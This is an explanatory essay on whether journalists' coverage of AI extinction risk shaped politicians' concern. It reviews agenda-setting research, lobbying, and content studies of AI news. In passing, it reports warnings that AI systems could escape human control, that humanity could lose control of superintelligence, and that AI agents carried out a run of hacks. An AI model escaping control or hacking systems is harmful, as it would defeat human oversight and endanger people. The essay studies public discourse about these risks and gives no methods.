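# How News Coverage Affects Politicians' Concern About AI Risk

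## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Political agenda setting is the process by which news coverage of an issue changes how much attention politicians give it. Scholars have studied it since the mid-1970s, mostly on subjects such as crime, the environment and foreign policy. Many people who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it also happened with their subject. They think politicians ignored the worst danger while journalists treated it as science fiction, and took it up once journalists treated it as serious. *The Overton Window widens*, an online post from March 2023, shows part of this reasoning. Its title refers to the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. In response to people who feared they would look strange if they raised the danger in public, the post lists mainstream outlets that had already covered it,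 including the New York Times and TIME.

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. It suits a test of the theory because politicians cannot observe it directly and have to rely on what others tell them, and because it long sounded like fiction, so journalists' treatment of it could matter. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, recalled that the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter that spring when asked about everyone on Earth dying. Within six weeks, CNN (2023) reported that hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the warning, explained the choice of wording in an article carried by The Living Library. He said that "existential risk" can mean many things to many people, and that the group did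 not want readers to think of a ruined economy.

### A chain of five links

The belief needs five things to happen in turn.

1. Journalists judge a risk serious or silly.
2. Their coverage shows that judgement.
3. Politicians notice the coverage.
4. Politicians speak about the risk.
5. Politicians act on it.

Any step in the chain can fail. A reporter may take the risk seriously and still write a story that readers see as a curiosity. In *Framing*, an essay on how news texts influence people, Entman (1993) warned that readers may not take away the angle a researcher finds in a text, because they bring their own ideas to it.

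Politicians may also miss the coverage. Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. The briefings began about a year and a half after the extinction warning made headlines. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) described 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians as only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks like writing a speech. These are a campaigner's impressions, not survey results, but they cast doubt on the idea that one burst of serious coverage is enough.

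Politicians who know about AI risk also don't necessarily speak about it. One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed took a public stance when asked, by endorsing a statement that mentions extinction. Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) put the campaign's backers at more than 125 by July. Some lawmakers may therefore have been silent earlier because nobody had asked them to speak. Moving from speaking to acting is even harder. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask what a lawmaker could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

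### From voters to politicians

The first studies of agenda setting examined voters. In *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963), the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

Two journalism professors, McCombs and Shaw, tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They sorted the answers into categories and did the same with the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis on each category in the main news items and in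 the voters' answers was +0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation does not prove influence. They had also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so the figure cannot show that any particular reader took a priority from any particular paper. (The correlation was 0.96 for the New York Times but 0.30 for Newsweek.) They still thought influence was the most likely explanation. They argued that it was implausible that voters and journalists were merely responding to the same events, because voters had hardly any way to follow a presidential campaign except through the news. That argument is good for voters but much weaker for a member of parliament, who has staff, colleagues, lobbyists and official briefings.

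Political scientists had meanwhile been asking why some problems reach decision-makers, who can attend to only a few at a time, while others never do (van Aelst, *Media, political agendas and public policy*, 2014). They considered the press one of several influences, and not a very important one. Researchers later combined the two lines of work to study how much news coverage shapes politicians' priorities. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts only eighteen empirical studies by the mid-2000s, then more than thirty between 2005 and 2015.

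Findings about how news coverage affects voters may not apply to politicians. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, a review of the early studies, pointed out that voters can start caring about an issue without giving anything up, while politicians have to take time, staff and money away from something else as rivals push other issues. For this reason, researchers mostly track what politicians say and do and seldom ask what concerns them, so their data would miss a minister who worries about AI but doesn't say so or act on it.

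### Amount, frame and seriousness

When people say that the press "took up" extinction, they may mean that it ran more stories about the risk, framed the risk differently, or stopped ridiculing the idea. Any of these can change without the others.

The amount of coverage is the easiest to measure. Fortune (2026) compared the public warnings of three researchers who had resigned from AI companies. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. In September 2026, a message from Jacob Coxon, also of Anthropic, passed 100 million views within days, though Fortune considered it nearly identical to Leike's. These figures are for social media views, not news stories, but they show how much attention can vary when the argument stays nearly the same.

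A frame is the angle from which a report presents an issue, which suggests what the problem is and who should act. By Entman's definition, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text may do only some of these. To show the power of framing, Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when they described the same programme as letting 400 people die.

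News outlets made the same range of choices in the weeks around Coxon's resignation. TheWrap presented AI as a gap in regulation, quoting a statement that AI companies largely govern themselves, unlike the medicine and energy industries. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented AI as a race and raised the question of why anyone would hurry towards a technology that its own builders think could destroy us.

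Both articles were sober. Whether an article is sober depends on what might be called the seriousness norm. This is journalists' shared sense of which topics deserve sober reporting and which they may ignore or joke about. Not all journalists follow it. The Daily Wire treated the same resignation as hysteria and scoffed at the idea that an entry-level employee with five months at Anthropic could already be a whistleblower. A researcher who only counts articles would score the Daily Wire article the same as the one in Axios.

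The seriousness of coverage differs from its frame because sober articles disagree about what the problem is. The frame can therefore change while the seriousness stays the same, and the belief about AI depends on the seriousness. The boundary is blurry, since mockery could be treated as a frame that defines the problem as imaginary, and anyone coding the articles would have to make some arbitrary calls. If the amount of coverage is what matters, a flood of jokes about killer robots should still push politicians to respond, whereas if seriousness matters, the jokes should have no effect or make politicians keep their distance. Most of the existing research cannot be used to test which is right because, as van Aelst notes, it deals mainly with how prominent an issue is and reveals little about how people define it. A finding that more stories lead to more questions in parliament therefore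 supports only part of the belief.

### Words and deeds

Symbolic action is what politicians say about an issue in posts, speeches, questions and hearings. On 8 January 2026, for example, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate in Britain's House of Lords on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). The debate counts as symbolic because debates of this kind don't make law. Substantial action consists of laws, budgets, rules and new institutions. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which places legal duties on companies that develop or sell AI systems in the EU.

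Walgrave and Van Aelst treat symbolic and substantive responses as ends of a continuum and see a problem with studying either end. Politicians make some statements only to get into the news, so finding that those statements follow the news shows little. Budgets change so slowly that a study could miss the influence of the press even if it existed. Quick reactions are usually symbolic because laws take time, so a study that covers only the weeks after a wave of coverage will find mostly statements.

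Politicians who voice concern about AI risk do not necessarily act on it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction warning. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch regards talk of extinction as a strategy that serves the industry, and this account fits that view. Even so, a study that measured only speeches would have counted von der Leyen as a politician influenced by the warning.

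### Three explanations of the same correlation

If articles about extinction increased and speeches about it increased a month later, that would do little to show that the articles caused the speeches. According to *One concept, many interpretations* (Sevenans, 2017), coverage counts as a cause only if it rises and falls with political attention, it comes first, no outside factor drives both, politicians are not driving the coverage, and they have a reason to respond to it. The standard method compares coverage in one period with politics in the next, which addresses the timing but leaves the other conditions open.

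The correlation has three possible explanations. Coverage may influence politicians. A common cause, such as an outside event or warning, may influence both journalists and politicians, so that coverage only seems to influence politicians. Or politicians may create the coverage themselves, as when a minister floats a plan in the newspapers and the bill that follows looks like a response to the coverage.

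| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Coverage moves politicians | They react after the stories and refer to them. Similar events that get little coverage bring little reaction. |
| A common cause moves both | Journalists and politicians point to the same event or warning. Politicians react even where coverage is thin, and the correlation shrinks once researchers account for the event. |
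| Politicians create the coverage | Their speeches, leaks or plans come before the stories, which name them as the source. |

The Lords debate looks like a case where news coverage and political concern share a common cause. Fairfax's question, which the House of Lords Library printed in its briefing for members, cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control. Fairfax also thanked ControlAI for help with the speech. A newspaper report on the MI5 warning could have preceded the debate without causing it.

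Researchers usually handle common causes by adding a measure of real-world conditions to their models, such as the number of deaths in car accidents. There is no such running count for extinction. The outside information that reaches politicians is mostly warnings and lobbying, and Sevenans observes that almost all research leaves these out. The omission could be large. García Martínez held more than 150 meetings with UK parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026, and a researcher working from newspaper archives and parliamentary transcripts would see none of them. Some people in the field think that such conversations matter most. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* suggests, only as an estimate, that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and gives this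 as the main reason they are not worried.

Yet the press played a part even in those meetings. García Martínez brought recent articles as a sign of public interest, and the lawmaker usually asked to keep them. Sevenans distinguishes between news that reveals something politicians would not otherwise have known and news that amplifies or interprets what they could have learned elsewhere. The press is necessary for a politician's reaction in the first case, and only makes it more likely in the second. Films had spread the idea of machines wiping out humanity decades earlier, so hardly any politician needed a newspaper to encounter it. If journalists affected politicians' concern about extinction, they probably did so by making a familiar idea more prominent or by making it respectable.

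## How journalists decide whether a technology risk is serious

Journalists usually judge whether a risk is serious through smaller choices about whom to call, which desk takes the story, whether other outlets have run it, and which headline and picture to use, rather than in an editorial meeting. They make most of these choices quickly and by habit. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett (1990) argued that journalists mostly "just know" what counts as news and would probably give a rationalisation if asked for their rule, so he looked for the rule in what they print.

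### Whose word counts

For most risks, reporters can interview people who have seen the damage or request accident reports. There are no such witnesses or records for human extinction from AI, and few reporters can check the technical argument themselves, so they rely heavily on the standing of the person giving the warning.

Bennett proposed that journalists at leading American news organisations practise indexing, which means they limit the range of views they report to the range officials voice. He expected reporters to watch prominent officials and groups with enough power to affect the outcome, and to pass over isolated dissenters. People outside government get a respectful hearing mainly when they say what some official is already saying. Otherwise they tend to appear in unfavourable stories about protest or lawbreaking. By this account, if someone chained himself to an AI company's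 gate, newspapers would cover him as a trespasser.

Bennett tested the idea on the New York Times' coverage of Nicaragua between January 1983 and October 1986. President Reagan wanted Congress to fund the contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing government. Two coders read index summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials and noted each opinion on the policy, who held it, and whether it was favourable. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government sources and 139 from Americans outside government. In polls, an average of almost 60 percent of the public opposed the policy, yet the news stories referred to polls only 30 times.

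The events of 1986 were a harder test. The White House backed a campaign that accused vulnerable members of the House of Representatives of being soft on communism, and the House reversed itself and voted for military aid. The share of opinions in the newspaper that came from opponents in Congress fell from 19 percent to 5 percent. For three years, opposition on the opinion pages had risen and fallen with opposition in Congress (the correlation was 0.63). It now fell to the bottom of its earlier range, even though three regular columnists kept attacking the war.

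A weakness of this test is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by what the Times reported, so an editor who lost interest in Nicaragua would have lowered both figures. He also admitted that one case is far from a general theory. John Zaller and Dennis Chiu later examined 42 foreign policy crises between 1945 and 1999 and found the press similarly docile, according to *Government's Little Helper*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. They added a refinement they called power indexing, in which reporters give most weight to the people best able to predict what will happen next.

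In foreign policy those people hold office, but in AI many of them run companies, because executives know what the next system can do and when the public will get it. Power indexing would therefore lead reporters to treat a chief executive's warning about extinction more seriously than a philosopher's identical argument. This prediction extrapolates from wars and crises to a different kind of subject. Bennett expected indexing to work most consistently for military, foreign and economic policy, and thought journalists would have little shared guidance where powerful groups had not taken clear sides, which was the case for AI extinction for years.

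Indexing predicts that journalists take up extinction risk after politicians do, which counts against the belief that politicians took it up because journalists did. The press has little reason to treat the risk as an open question while officials are silent, and coverage broadens once they start to argue about it. Bennett once complained to Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, that the networks had dropped El Salvador as soon as Congress agreed on a policy, although much in the country had stayed the same. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent. An editor who thinks like this would wait for a senator to mention extinction before giving it much space.

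### From unworthy to debatable

In *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on the media and Vietnam, the press scholar Daniel Hallin sorted views into three spheres according to how journalists treat them. The journalism professor Jay Rosen explained the model in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The sphere of consensus is at the center and contains beliefs that everyone supposedly shares, so journalists feel no duty to report opposing views. The sphere of legitimate controversy surrounds it and includes elections and legislative debates, where journalists try to be balanced. The sphere of deviance lies outside both and contains views that journalists and mainstream politicians consider unworthy of a hearing, so journalists leave them out or present them as radical or impossible.

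A warning about extinction that falls in the sphere of deviance will probably be met with silence or a joke. The White House press secretary's laughter in 2023 fits this pattern. Once the warning enters the sphere of legitimate controversy, reporters are likely to start quoting a worried scientist alongside one who isn't worried. Campaigners who hoped for alarm may see such an article as dismissive, but its balance is a sign that reporters now accept the warning as a subject for serious debate.

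The model is more useful for describing a move between spheres than for predicting one. Rosen points out that views usually change spheres without any announcement, and that journalists often could not give a plausible reason for the change. He says it can happen when a presidential candidate makes an issue legitimate just by talking about it, when prominent people begin to doubt what everyone had accepted, or when public opinion shifts. With so many possible causes, the model can fit nearly any history. It also invites circular reasoning, because researchers have to infer a topic's sphere from the coverage and may then use the sphere to explain that coverage.

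Hallin's own case points to officials as the main cause. The Los Angeles Times review of his book, *The Uncensored War*, concluded that the media begin to question government policy only when the government appears indecisive. It also reported his finding that coverage of the Tet offensive, the communist attacks of 1968 that supposedly turned Americans against the war, at first rallied them behind it. By this account, the press followed a change of mood that had other causes.

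Rosen thought the internet had weakened journalists' control over these boundaries. Readers had been connected to the newspaper but not to one another, and now they could find out how many people shared a view that the press treated as fringe. Worry that AI could cause human extinction spread this way, on blogs and forums where people could take it seriously without an editor's permission. Hallin replied that he was not sure opinion on the internet was any closer to real public opinion. This matters because politicians may see a large online following as either a constituency or a few very active people.

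### Standing that comes from attention

The oldest of the theories supports the belief most strongly. In a 1948 essay, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton described status conferral, the standing that a person or issue gains from appearing in respected media. They thought audiences reasoned in a circle, assuming that people who matter get attention and that anyone who gets attention must therefore matter. Coverage did not have to include praise to have this effect, because an editor's decision to give somebody space already marked them as important.

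Status conferral predicts that AI extinction risk becomes a respectable topic after respected outlets cover it, whether or not officials have said anything. Mocking coverage probably doesn't always help, although a strict reading of the theory implies that it would, because mockery is also attention. A politician who reads that only cranks fear AI learns that the subject is well known but also that it is embarrassing. A milder version, in which a subject gains standing from sober coverage by an outlet the reader respects, is closer to what people who work on AI risk have in mind. The online post about the widening Overton window relied on this version when it listed famous newspapers.

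| Theory | What should happen with a speculative risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Officials start to disagree about the risk, and coverage then broadens | Leading outlets cover it at length and soberly while officials say nothing |
| Hallin's spheres | Silence or ridicule gives way to balanced reporting | Reporters treat believers and doubters as equals from the start |
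| Status conferral | Respected outlets cover the risk, and its standing then rises | Heavy coverage leaves its standing where it was |

The theories can all be partly right. A senator's remark about extinction might lead a newspaper to cover the risk, and the article might then make it easier for other senators to speak about it. Someone who looked only at the article's effect on other senators would miss the first senator's role and credit the press with the whole change.

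### Which desk takes the story

A warning about AI can go to the technology, politics or culture desk, and each works differently. Technology reporters deal with companies and their products every day. Political reporters routinely call ministers and their opponents, so indexing should be strongest among them. Culture writers are freer to compare the warning with a film.

The evidence that a story's desk affects its coverage is indirect. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites a Dutch study from 2020 in which business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes similar results for English-language news about generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. Articles about business tended to be positive or neutral, while articles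 about security and regulation tended to be neutral or negative. These results make it plausible that extinction would sound more serious in a story about regulation than in one about a product launch, but because they compare publications or subjects, they don't show how a different desk would have covered the same story.

### Copying between outlets

Journalists also look at what other journalists have covered. Vliegenthart and Walgrave (2008), in *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting*, give three reasons. Journalists have little contact with their audience, so they use other outlets' coverage as a clue to what is important. Repeating a competitor's choice confirms that the choice was sound, which maintains a shared definition of news. And an outlet that ignores a successful story may lose readers to one that runs it.

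The second reason could matter most for a risk that sounds like fiction. A reporter who writes seriously about human extinction may look gullible unless they can point to colleagues who have already done so.

Vliegenthart and Walgrave measured copying among five newspapers and four television channels in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. Coders sorted 180,265 news items into 25 broad issues. The researchers then tested whether other outlets' recent coverage helped predict how much attention an outlet gave an issue on a given day, beyond what its own earlier coverage predicted. Other outlets' coverage improved the predictions most when it came one day earlier. The improvement was half as large with a two-day gap and a fifth as large with a two-week gap. Most copying therefore happens quickly, and if no other outlet picks up an article on extinction within a few days, probably none will.

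Television channels followed newspapers more than the reverse. All 20 estimates of a newspaper's influence on a television channel were statistically significant. Newspapers barely followed one another, with 15 of the 20 estimates insignificant or negative. Copying was also weaker between Dutch-language and French-language outlets, and it almost disappeared in the month before a national election, when every outlet was following the politicians instead. What looks like many outlets rushing to cover a story may therefore be mostly broadcasters working from that morning's front pages.

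There are reasons for caution in applying these results to AI. Vliegenthart and Walgrave did not measure events outside the media, so what looks like copying may be two outlets responding a few hours apart to the same disaster or announcement. Their data also predate online news, which they expected to speed up copying. Most importantly, they measured only how much attention an issue got. Their results therefore cannot confirm that outlets also copy each other's tone, for example that a sober article in one newspaper leads another to stop joking about the subject.

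### One warning written twice

The final choices are the headline, the picture and the wording. Suppose a computer science professor tells a conference that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone by 2050. The two invented reports below both give the professor's odds and date correctly.

Journalists may dismiss a technology risk because it resembles science fiction or because everyday technology seems too unreliable to be dangerous. For example, a tabloid might report a professor's estimate of a one in ten chance that robots will kill everyone by 2050 under the headline "Be nice to your toaster, says doomsday prof". The story might mention Arnold Schwarzenegger and printers that can't connect to wifi, but not how the professor reached the estimate.

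> *Scientist puts risk of human extinction from AI at one in ten*
>
> Advanced AI could escape human control and has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction by 2050, a professor of computer science told a conference on Tuesday. Another researcher at the meeting called the estimate guesswork. The science ministry said it was reviewing its rules on AI testing.

The sober report gives the professor's field and describes a mechanism, loss of control. The joke calls the professor a "boffin" and adds killer robots, which the professor never mentioned. An editor would probably illustrate the sober report with a photograph of the speaker or a data centre, and the joke with a metal skull with red eyes. The sober report also contains more disagreement, since it quotes a critic who has a reason for doubting the number. The doubt in the joke comes from the writer, who offers a faulty printer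 as evidence. The sober reporter also asks a ministry for a response, which tells readers that this is a matter for government. That cue may be the most important for politicians, because it gives them a role in the story.

A reporter who has to explain an event that has never happened will refer to something readers know. For AI that is often *The Terminator*, which makes the risk easy to joke about. But a danger can be familiar from fiction and still be taken seriously. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a lethal microbe, was a bestseller shortly before scientists began to worry publicly about genetic engineering. Governments took the dangers of both technologies seriously. Whether a reporter has a credible person to quote instead of the film may matter more than the film itself.

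### What news coverage of AI has contained

Studies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found that the press focused mostly on topics other than extinction. According to Allaham and colleagues, *An industry-led debate*, a 2018 report on British coverage, found that right-leaning outlets stressed automation, national security and investment, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. In Canada, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, researchers found mainstream media reluctant to cover controversies about AI at all, and linked this reluctance to a national effort to promote the industry and to journalists' weak position when facing technical experts. A study of mostly American coverage from 2010 to 2022 found that 47 percent of articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned risk. The risks it looked for were cybercrime, false information, surveillance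 and biased data.

These studies fit poorly with the memory that the press treated AI as science fiction. A 2022 report on German coverage was even titled *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. That memory could still be right. Content analysts usually read the text and not the pictures, so they may miss science-fiction imagery. A few mocking articles about extinction could also have made a strong impression on people who cared about extinction, even if many sober articles about hiring software ran at the same time.

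Coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT was released. In Swedish opinion pieces, the emphasis moved towards short-term risks from 2022 onwards, according to a study by Bruinsma and colleagues. They found 318 pieces from between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three coders noted whether a risk was central to the argument and whether it was short-term (concrete and near) or long-term (hypothetical or existential). Bruinsma and colleagues also write, however, that much media attention went to long-term risk and extinction after March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development.

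Academics wrote 31 of the 74 Swedish opinion pieces and politicians wrote 14, in a country where parties have traditionally led opinion and where parliament had been fairly quiet about AI. Under a strict version of indexing, editors would have given people outside politics less room. But this is limited evidence against indexing, because opinion pages exist partly to print outsiders, and the sample is small and includes pieces that mention no risk. It shows that academics could get published without waiting for politicians, but not that news reporters treated them as equally authoritative.

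*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest count of the AI harms reported in the news. The researchers searched a database of online news for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept those from national outlets with a rating for political leaning, and were able to download 42,853. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported an effect of AI and summarised the harms in them. That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand to create a set of categories, and the model sorted the rest.

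| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles that report a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article can be in several rows. The existential share is about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded. This overstates coverage of extinction, because the category also includes loss of control over AI, wars that result from it, and AI that works against human interests. The researchers call existential risk a small but not entirely insignificant part of the reporting. They think journalists are more interested in harms that are already visible than in what public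 figures say about superintelligence.

The figure is approximate for other reasons too. The model put about 15 percent of the hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category. Nearly three quarters of the articles could not be downloaded, many because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented. Indexing and copying both give leading newspapers a special role, and politicians read them, so a study of freely available news could miss the articles that mattered. The study also gives an article about extinction the same weight whether it ran on the front page or at the bottom of a website.

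Existential risk had a similar share in most regions, with 6.7 percent in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe, and societal risks came first in every region. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence or shared ideas of newsworthiness may be making coverage similar across regions. News outlets copying each other would have the same effect, as would ChatGPT coming out everywhere at nearly the same time.

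### Left and right

Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harms and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. This gap may not hold in the United States alone. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* is the better source for American outlets. In it, Allaham and colleagues applied much the same method to the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Of the 31,252 articles they downloaded from the same period, 12,385 reported a harm. They sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The model was much more accurate with these categories, scoring 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for the categories in the 27-country study.

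The seven categories group extinction with chatbots that give bad answers, under failures and limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles, but the figure doesn't show how often extinction came up.

The American part of the sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The largest differences between left and right had to do with familiar political quarrels:

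| Type of risk | Left-leaning US outlets | Right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

Outlets on the left and right both wrote about misuse and discrimination but focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that AI was suppressing conservative opinion, while left-leaning outlets reported that it was spreading far-right content or denying mortgages to people of colour.

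In coverage of system failures, Allaham and colleagues noticed that right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI with dangerous abilities, including the chance that it might annihilate humankind, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that works badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily. The researchers found none of the politicised language here that they saw in stories about misuse and discrimination, so in late 2024 extinction did not yet look like a party issue in the American press. However, the evidence for the contrast between outlets is a handful of quoted examples, and only 5.8 percent of the American articles, roughly 460, came from outlets rated as right-leaning.

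An article can dwell on catastrophe without taking it seriously. In their 2025 studies, Allaham and colleagues recorded which harms an article reported, and Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether the harm was near or distant, but neither group recorded whether the writer was joking. The Daily Wire's scoffing article of September 2026 would therefore have counted as coverage of the risk in either study, and so would both of the invented reports about the professor.

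Coders could make the missing measurement without much difficulty by recording, month by month, whether journalists give the credentials of the person giving the warning, use film imagery, quote a critic with an argument, and ask an official to respond. Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of articles, so their 7.2 percent figure cannot show whether extinction got more space after the 2023 warning, much less whether journalists treated it with more respect. Without dates for the change in tone, nobody can tell whether journalists became serious before politicians did, as the belief requires, or after, as indexing would predict.

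## Who supplies journalists with stories about AI risk

News stories about extinction risk from AI nearly always start with someone outside the newsroom, such as an executive, researcher, campaigner or minister. A charity may even pay the reporter's salary. If these outsiders decide what journalists treat as serious, the press only passes their views on to politicians. Journalists have their own influence only to the extent that they choose among the stories they are offered or change them.

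### Companies and governments

*Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* (Tsimpoukis, 2025) examines who shaped the discussion of AI in France from January 2012 to June 2022. It covers 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. Software grouped passages by the words that tended to appear together, and Tsimpoukis treated each group as a frame. Tsimpoukis also mapped the people and organisations that newspaper articles often named together.

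Between 2016 and 2019, most of the names in French coverage of AI belonged to technology companies and their leaders, French and European politicians, carmakers, or defence and aerospace firms. The one exception was a small cluster around the left-wing newspaper L'Humanité, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Tsimpoukis concludes that company launches and government announcements put AI on the French agenda, and cites similar results from Britain, where industry announcements dominated coverage, and the Netherlands, where reporters' main sources were technology companies, scientific institutions and the car industry.

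The French figures probably overstate the industry's influence on coverage. Half of the articles (6,905) come from Les Échos and La Tribune, business newspapers that would write mostly about companies no matter who suggested the story. Counting names also doesn't distinguish companies that supplied a story from companies the story criticizes, since an article that attacks Google and one that copies its press release both name Google.

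The effect of government is easier to see. The number of articles rose sharply in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. Frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55 percent of the newspaper text from 2016 to 2019. Ministers give reporters a scheduled event and an official document, and get publicity for their plans in return. But Macron was promoting growth and independence from foreign technology companies rather than warning about AI. This kind of coverage also gives the least support to the idea that the press influences politicians, because a politician started it.

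Frames about risk emerged in French newspapers in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter on autonomous weapons published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that warns about AI. Later criticism was more concrete. In 2019, local opposition politicians objected when the city of Nice tried out facial recognition at its carnival. From 2020, left-leaning newspapers wrote more about surveillance and freedoms, and right-leaning ones more about innovation and the economy. Extinction risk gives reporters no local dispute of this kind to cover. On Facebook, a frame about apocalyptic scenarios, including zombies and AI taking control, accounted for 5.23 percent of the text. The pages most associated with it dealt with mysticism and literature, so an editor who saw the idea there had little reason to take it seriously.

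The newspaper part of the French study ends five months before ChatGPT came out. Since then, company leaders have given journalists forecasts as well as products to cover. *Sincerity Wins The War*, an essay in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, criticizes an Axios story in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. According to the essay, Amodei gave no data and Axios did not ask for any. Reporters would behave this way under power indexing, and the executive gets a headline and becomes an authority on the dangers of his own product. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

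Companies also give news organisations money. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism groups, including the Associated Press and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab (2025), and it then agreed to fund four new local newsrooms at Axios. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training that began with two journalism schools.

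It is hard to say how this money affects coverage. Axios published its alarming article on the extinction debate in September 2026 despite its deal with OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI had not bought reassuring coverage. Someone who thinks that alarm is good for AI companies would instead take the article as a sign that OpenAI had bought coverage that served its interests.

### Researchers and people who resign

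Researchers can explain the danger to reporters as experts. A researcher who resigns also gives them inside knowledge and a news event, and reaches people a technical paper would not. In the TIME article *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credited Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic with drawing public attention to AI safety.

A departing employee's message probably doesn't explain the surge in attention by itself, because Jan Leike's similar message in 2024 drew far less. One possible explanation is a run of hacks by AI agents shortly before Coxon spoke, mentioned in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026). Another is a publicity campaign. *AI Safety, Explained*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), describes what appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The hacks would be a common cause, whereas a campaign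 would mean that someone had organised the surge as well as supplying the message.

Critics on the left and right faulted the reporting for the same omission. The Daily Wire complained that national coverage left out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and Bode made fun of his four months there. Readers needed that fact to judge how much he could have seen, but critics who mention only those months omit that Coxon had also worked at OpenAI.

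Journalists can also change a warning as they pass it on. In September 2026, Axios quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected that humans would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better safety methods, and that most people could then die. The article explained that inside a laboratory, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It then compared this to Boeing's head of safety giving passengers the same odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison presented a speculative estimate as a company's failure to make its product safe, which politicians already know how to regulate.

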